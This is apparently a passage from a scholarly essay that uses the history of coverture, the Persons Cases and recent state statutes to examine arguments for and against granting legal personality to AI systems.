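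Mary also had a legal position apart from Thomas's business. She had her own farm, and if she were widowed she could sign for herself. Under functional recognition, an AI agent would have no legal position beyond the tasks it did for other people. The attorney rule therefore shows that the arrangement can work, but gives no reason to expect it to lead to anything more.

### Whether personality needs a clear border

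Kurki admits that the Bundle Theory has fuzzy borders, and Folková notes that it sets no minimum number of incidents for a legal person. This vagueness hardly matters for most purposes. In *United States v. Yazell*, for example, the justices argued about whether Ethel Mae Yazell could bind her separate property, and did not need to decide how much of a legal person she was. The vagueness matters more if a statute denies "legal personhood" to AI, as Utah's does, because a court may then have to decide where personhood begins.

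In *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel proposes a simpler test, the Fundamental Rights View, under which a legal person is whatever holds fundamental legal rights. These rights protect its basic interests, do not easily give way to competing interests, and let it or its representative go to court. Under this test, babies are legal persons and most animals are not, and there is no need to count incidents. Kurki treats this as a new version of the Orthodox View, though Fasel presents the two as different.

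A feme covert is a hard case for Fasel's test. The law protected her life, but she normally needed her husband's agreement to sue, and he might be the person she needed protection from. Fasel does not require all legal persons to have the same rights, so he could call her a legal person with weak protection. That is plausible, but it brings back the differences of degree that the simpler definition left out.

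Fasel also doubts that there is only one bundle. Different areas of law may use different ideas of a person, with overlapping features but none common to all. In a 2020 case about a citizens' initiative to give primates fundamental rights, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court accepted that the Civil Code's definition of a person did not apply throughout Swiss law. Coverture fits this approach well, since church courts and common-law courts treated wives differently.

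Kurki's theory treats the incidents of legal personality as separable but connected, and coverture also supports this view. Owning property was of limited use to a wife who could not sue to protect it, which is partly why fathers appointed trustees. The early American married women's property acts also caused problems by separating ownership from control. Lawmakers can separate the incidents, but they may work badly on their own.

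Justice Barbara Jaffe of New York seems to reject partial personality in a 2015 chimpanzee case. In a passage quoted by Alexander and colleagues, she describes the law's sorting of entities as "all-or-nothing". Yet in another passage from the same opinion, quoted by Fasel, she calls the decision "largely context-specific" and admits that courts do not always make it consistently. The two passages are compatible because one court may have to answer yes or no when it asks whether a particular woman can sue alone, while another court gives a different answer about the same woman. A wife in 1765 faced many such questions, and the answers did not all agree.

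### Whether partial status makes the law incoherent

Alexander and colleagues worry more about contradictions than borders. They want legal rules to be coherent as a whole, not arbitrary or ad hoc. They think lawmakers have three coherent options for AI. An AI system can remain an object. Lawmakers can create a fictional person, such as a company, with rights and duties relating to the system. Or they can recognise the system itself as a non-fictional person, as they do a human, with fundamental rights that a legislature cannot withdraw at will. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer recognition for some future systems, but not for those of 2025.

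They reject hybrids, such as the "electronic personality" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 so that advanced robots could be responsible for the damage they caused. They argue that creating a fictional person means appointing humans to act for it. Declaring that a robot has a few rights of its own doesn't appoint anyone to act for it, and cannot make the robot able to act for itself.

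Alexander and colleagues cite women's history in support, listing women among the groups whose hybrid status was incoherent until later law corrected it. Their main example is Canada, where women could vote in federal elections from 1918 but did not count as "persons" who could sit in the Senate until a court ruling in 1929.

They can find plenty more evidence in coverture. Blackstone gave conflicting reasons for its rules, and Parliament had to correct the 1870 Act's treatment of wives' debts in 1874.

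The same history also counts against them. Coverture contained contradictions from the start yet lasted for centuries. When American legislators began to dismantle it, they were mainly worried about debt. The 1882 Act was also a hybrid, since a wife could make contracts but was liable only to the extent of her separate property, and English courts applied that rule for about fifty years. So a partial status can be untidy and still work, at least for the people who benefit from it.

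Some partial statuses are coherent. Kurki describes a Finnish law on children's membership of religious communities. The adults with custody decide for a child under twelve. From twelve, nobody can change the child's membership without the child's written consent. At fifteen the child can join or leave with the adults' written consent, and at eighteen no consent is necessary. These steps make sense because children become more capable as they grow up. Under coverture, marriage and widowhood changed a woman's legal powers but not her abilities, and much of the incoherence came from that mismatch. A limited status for AI would avoid the same problem only if its limits matched what the systems could do.

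The main argument against hybrids is that a declaration cannot make a robot able to act for itself. Coverture cannot test this argument, because wives could already act for themselves and the law only had to stop preventing them.

The history does show a practical risk for people who deal with a partial legal person. Suppose that lawmakers let an AI agent own £500 and made it liable for its own contracts up to that amount. Like the coachmaker in 1883, a supplier who sold it £2,000 of goods would have a valid contract but no way to collect most of the money. Alexander and colleagues similarly argue that it would be useless to sue an AI person with no assets. Registration had reduced this problem for married traders in English cities, because a lender could check who would owe the debt.

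## Does coverture show that personality is granted and can be changed?

A wife could have some incidents of legal personality and not others only because somebody had the power to grant and withdraw them. Several writers on AI mention married women, usually in passing and alongside slaves, to show that this power exists.

In *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White argue that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality. To show that it is not necessary, they cite companies, temples, idols, and the ships that a claimant can sue under English admiralty law. To show that it is not sufficient, they cite Roman households, American slaves, and English wives before the mid-nineteenth century, who "for most purposes" had no personality separate from their husbands'. Their one sentence about wives is accurate, but taking personality from a human is not the same as giving it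 to a machine, so the case for AI depends on the nonhuman examples, such as ships and temples.

Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, devotes a section of *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) to women. She covers the married women's property acts, the vote and the loss of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. She also cites *State v. Black*, in which North Carolina's highest court held that a husband could not be convicted of beating his wife unless he injured her permanently or acted with great cruelty or malice. From this history, and that of Black and Indigenous Americans, she concludes that personhood has always been flexible, and that lawmakers have often drawn its limits for bad reasons. Debates about the rights of a sentient AI may one day look like an extension of these earlier debates about personhood.

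Forrest writes that women's legal status kept them from owning property for almost the first hundred years of the United States, but unmarried women and widows could own it, and wives could own land. This mistake obscures the best evidence for her own view. A woman could lose her savings simply by marrying, which clearly shows that the law could grant a capacity and withdraw it.

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, distinguishes two reasons for granting personality. The instrumental reason is that personality would be useful to the legal system, as it is for companies. The inherent reason is that the entity matters morally. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons on either ground, but that neither ground yet shows that they should. The inherent reason is the one that applies to women. In the 2026 chapter,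 Chesterman calls personhood "a political achievement" whose growth reflects "evolving moral sentiment, not ontological discovery". A few pages later, however, Chesterman draws the lesson from emancipation that the law recognizes more persons "when confronted with undeniable moral evidence", which no AI system has yet provided.

These two claims are in tension, because a legislature that responds to evidence has learned a fact. They can be reconciled if the facts were available all along and moral sentiment determined when lawmakers acted on them. Coverture fits this account well. Common lawyers let wives act as their husbands' attorneys and let widows run their own affairs, so people already knew before 1882 that a married woman could manage money. But then "undeniable" is the wrong word for the evidence, since people had denied or ignored it for centuries.

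### A line Blackstone did not write

Both of Chesterman's works quote Blackstone as saying that "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". They cite Holcombe's *Wives & Property* (1983), a history of the English reforms. The first half of the quotation is close to Blackstone's chapter on marriage, where he calls husband and wife "one person in law", but the second half is not in that chapter.

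In *Feminism and the Law*, a message to an email list on American English, Baker (2003) doubted that Blackstone had written the line anywhere. Baker had found similar words in a 1928 opinion by a Tennessee federal judge. Fred Shapiro, who was editing a dictionary of quotations at Yale, replied that the line was much older and supplied an 1853 version by Lucretia Mott, the American campaigner for women's rights. Baker then traced it to an 1849 lecture in which Mott quoted the *Introduction to American Law* by Timothy Walker, a Cincinnati lawyer: "marriage makes the husband and wife one person, and that person is the husband". In her 1853 speech, reprinted in Speaking While Female's *Put Woman on a Par With Man*, Mott also credited the thought to "a Walker, I think".

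Walker was attacking the doctrine. In the passage Mott quoted, he calls the law of husband and wife "a disgrace to any civilized nation" and demands reform. Later readers have treated his summary as a statement of the law, but it makes coverture look simpler than it was. Prosecutors could indict a wife, which would have been impossible if the husband had really been the only person.

Still, as Walker noticed and Naffine (2025) points out in *Manning the Law*, coverture enlarged the husband's legal personality as well as shrinking the wife's, which Blackstone's wording obscures. When Mary married Thomas in the earlier example, he gained her £100, the rent from her farm and a veto over her lawsuits. Naffine criticises Kurki for mentioning only the wife's loss. The criticism matters for AI too, because it raises the question of who gains when an entity has no legal standing and who would gain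 if it acquired some. Chesterman, for example, worries that the most likely winners from creating electronic persons would be the companies that could shift their liabilities onto them.

### Whether the law makes persons or finds them

In *Who are law's persons?*, Naffine (2003) describes a deep division among jurists. Some think the legal person should match a being who exists before the law does, marked out by human nature, a soul or the capacity to reason. Others treat the legal person as an abstraction that lawmakers create and can attach to whatever they like.

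In her 2025 book, Naffine argues that powerful men modelled the law's persons on themselves and then believed that the law merely reflected men's natural superiority. The reasoning was circular, because the law had given men the property, education and offices that made them look superior. Naffine cites John Stuart Mill's point that nobody knows what women would be like without patriarchy. Blackstone's rule on wills is a small example of the same circularity. The law gave a wife's money to her husband, which made her easier to coerce, and then presumed that he was coercing her.

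The best test of the two views is a group of decisions known as the Persons Cases, which Naffine describes in *Policing the Legal Person*. Between the 1860s and the 1920s, women asked courts, mostly English ones, to rule that they were "persons" under statutes that opened some activity to persons. Judges refused to let them vote in Manchester, sit on the London County Council or take a seat in the House of Lords. In a case reported in 1914, Gwyneth Bebb, who had earned top marks in law at Oxford, challenged the Law Society's refusal to let her sit the solicitors' examinations. The governing Act said that no "person" could practise without being admitted and enrolled. The courts held that women had never been attorneys and so were not persons under the Act.

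In *Edwards v. Canada* (1929), a case brought by five Canadian women, the Privy Council in London held that women were among the "persons" who could sit in Canada's Senate. The Privy Council was then Canada's final court of appeal. Lord Sankey called the exclusion of women from public office "a relic of days more barbarous than ours". He wrote that if anyone asked why the word should include women, "the obvious answer is why should it not".

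Lord Sankey wrote as though he were discovering what the word "person" had always meant. If it had always included women, they had been eligible for the Senate since Canada's constitution took effect in 1867, and earlier officials had misread the word. In practice, the ruling gave women a power that nobody would have let them use the day before. The different outcomes in Bebb's case and *Edwards* are also hard to explain as a discovery. The statutes and the courts were different, but the word was the same. Women had not become more capable in the years between, and the judges in Bebb's case had not ruled against her for lack of evidence of her ability.

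So the Persons Cases support the view that the law creates legal persons, although judges who grant personhood may say they are only recognising it. The cases do not show that women in general lacked legal personality until 1929. Canadian women could already vote in federal elections by then, and the question before the court concerned only one office. That question also concerned all women, whereas coverture applied only to wives.

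Legal recognition as persons also did not give women everything that seemed to go with it. Naffine notes that a husband could lawfully rape his wife until the 1990s. In 1954, a quarter of a century after *Edwards*, Norval Morris, later dean of law at Adelaide, and A. L. Turner defended this rule. They could accept that a wife was a person and still argue that it "would be intolerable" if the threat of prosecution deterred a husband whose wife refused him.

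Patent offices have since faced a similar question about AI. Chesterman recounts that in 2019 Stephen Thaler filed patent applications naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. The American office refused, partly because the statutes referred to an inventor as "himself" or "herself". The British office accepted that DABUS had created the inventions but held that an inventor had to be a natural person. Like the court in Bebb's case, the British office did not base its decision on a lack of ability. But Bebb wanted to be a solicitor and lost something when the court refused her, whereas Thaler brought the patent applications and nothing suggests that DABUS wanted a patent.

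### What each reading would ask of an AI system

The history supports more than one account of why coverture ended. Holcombe's publisher describes a moral and political campaign in England, where organised feminism emerged in the 1850s to win property reform. Ablow, in *‘One Flesh,’ One Person, and the 1870 Married Women’s Property Act*, reports that progressives thought spouses could fully enter into each other's feelings only if they were legal equals. The earliest American acts, by contrast, owed more to worries about debt and to fathers' wish to protect gifts to their daughters. A writer who cites coverture in support of AI personality therefore has to say which part of its history is the precedent.

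If reform corrected a wrong done to women, the precedent supports recognising AI systems that turn out to matter morally. Chesterman sets a high standard for such recognition, requiring a machine to demonstrate that it experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts as it does. The last two conditions are stricter than anything the law requires of humans, since a newborn baby is a legal person but meets neither. The treatment of wives seems to have been wrong more because they had experiences, and plans that the law frustrated, than because they met those two conditions.

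Forrest sets a lower standard. She defines sentience in AI as some combination of solving unfamiliar problems and being aware of itself and its place in the world, and says that if people cannot tell whether a system is sentient, "the ethical tie" should go to the AI. This makes recognition much easier to justify, but under her definition a system could count as sentient without feeling anything. Forrest would also limit the rights that came with recognition. She worries, for example, that an AI with unlimited free speech could flood the public with manipulative misinformation.

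Either standard needs evidence, and the history of wives is a reason for caution about relying on people's own statements that they are content. Opponents of reform often said that women were. In her 1853 speech, Mott described a clergyman in Auburn, New York, who happily reported that the ladies of his congregation felt no chains. She replied that people confined by custom for long enough may come to think their servitude is good. If she was right, a wife's statement that she had all the rights she wanted was weak evidence that she did. An AI system's statements are even weaker evidence, whether it asks for rights or disclaims them, because its developers can train it to do either. Mott could also point to women who ran shops on Nantucket while their husbands were at sea, and to the many women who did complain. Nobody has comparable evidence about what an AI system would want if its developers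 had not shaped its answers.

If coverture ended because reform suited creditors and fathers, the case for AI personality depends on whether it would solve a problem for the people who deal with AI, not on whether AI is sentient. Chopra and White are more useful on that question than the history. They ask who should bear the loss when software makes a contract that its operator did not expect. This would happen if a firm told an AI agent to buy one van and it ordered ten.

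If the law treats the agent as a tool, the firm has to pay for all ten, though it may recover the cost from the agent's designer. A court could instead ask whether the seller had reason to believe the firm would agree to the order. If ten vans was an obvious mistake, the firm would owe nothing. The law could also treat the software as the firm's legal agent without making it a person, much as Roman law let slaves make contracts for their masters. The firm could then disown an order that went beyond the authority it had given or appeared to give, and the seller could not sue the software.

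Making the agent a legal person would change this last arrangement only by letting the seller sue the agent for exceeding its authority. Chopra and White think people seldom rely on such claims. They add that it may be unclear whom to sue, since a system made of many communicating copies of one program could count as one entity or as many. They conclude that contracts alone do not justify personality for AI. A creditor in 1870 had a much stronger reason to want wives to be liable for their own debts, because wives were easy to identify, many had property or wages, and the old rules often left a shopkeeper with nobody to sue.

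### The objection that the comparison demeans women

Chesterman calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous" because it risks trivialising the achievement of human rights and overlooks the difference between feeling something and simulating it. People readily attribute feelings to machines that have a face, a voice or even just a name, which Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy". On this objection, a person who compares a chatbot to a wife under coverture mistakes simulated feelings for real ones and insults the wife.

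The best reply is that the argument need not compare women with machines. Chopra and White's sentence about wives describes what the law once did, and implies nothing about whether software resembles them. The way judges treated Gwyneth Bebb can show that statutory words are flexible, even if DABUS is not like her.

This reply works, but it gives up the moral force of the comparison. If the example shows only that legal categories are flexible, the company shows it equally well without offending anyone. The examples of wives and slaves also suggest that a refusal might be unjust, but that suggestion depends on a likeness between the people whom the law excluded and the systems it now excludes. Anyone who wants to make the moral comparison has to supply the evidence of experience that Chesterman asks for. Chesterman accepts that if machines ever showed consciousness, emotion and self-reflective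 reasoning, denying them recognition "might echo past exclusions". The objection therefore depends on the evidence so far, and better evidence could answer it.

Naffine objects that theorists of personhood hurry past women to reach topics they find more exciting, and better evidence about machines would not answer this objection. In his first book on the subject, Kurki set women aside because their status had varied so much between jurisdictions, yet he discussed foetuses, rivers and AI. In his second, he mentions coverture in the introduction but soon moves on. Naffine warns that leaving women out of legal theory risks "another variety of coverture". Kurki's reason for setting women aside is a poor one, because a status that changed when a woman married, and differed from state to state, is useful for studying what legal personality is.

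### Whether the circle of persons shrinks

Legislatures removed nearly all of coverture, so it could be changed. Chesterman writes that the circle of legal personality widens slowly "but rarely shrinks". The 2020 article adds that regimes that took recognition away "have tended to be among the most despicable".

This claim may well be right about which kinds of being count as persons at all, but it is less reliable about what those persons can do. Laura Edwards writes for the National Constitution Center that wives lost powers when American states adopted Blackstone's synthesis, and that married mothers in New York lost their right to guardianship of their children in 1862. Forrest and Naffine both treat the loss of the constitutional right to abortion as a more recent contraction. Women remained legal persons through all of these changes, even as they lost important rights.

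The distinction affects how risky it would be to grant personality to AI. A legislature that created an electronic person for convenience could abolish it once it was no longer convenient, as courts in some countries can order a company to be wound up. If the legislature had granted personality because the system mattered morally, withdrawing it would be much harder to justify. Lawmakers who are unsure which kind of grant they are making have a reason to wait.

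Some American states have legislated on AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute bars granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 statute forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Tennessee followed in 2026. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a "person" in 2023, though commentators disagree about whether that amounts to a ban. Chesterman lists a law of this general type, which would reserve personality for humans and their collective institutions, among the options for governing very advanced AI. One purpose would be to prevent "judicial drift".

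These laws confirm that legislatures regard personality as something they can give or refuse, though they take it from no one, because AI never had it. Utah's wording is more thorough than Idaho's because it covers both of the views that Naffine describes. A Utah judge could neither make an AI system a person nor claim to have found that it already was one. Idaho's text mentions only granting, which might leave room to argue that a court was recognising a status and not conferring it, though an Idaho judge would probably dismiss that argument quickly.

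A later legislature can repeal any of these statutes by an ordinary vote. Until one does, the statutes rule out the approach of the five Canadian women, who asked the courts to read "persons" to include women. The judges who turned Gwyneth Bebb away could have read "person" that way too, but they chose to read it narrowly. Even if an AI system someday met Chesterman's standard, a judge in Utah could not read the word to include it.
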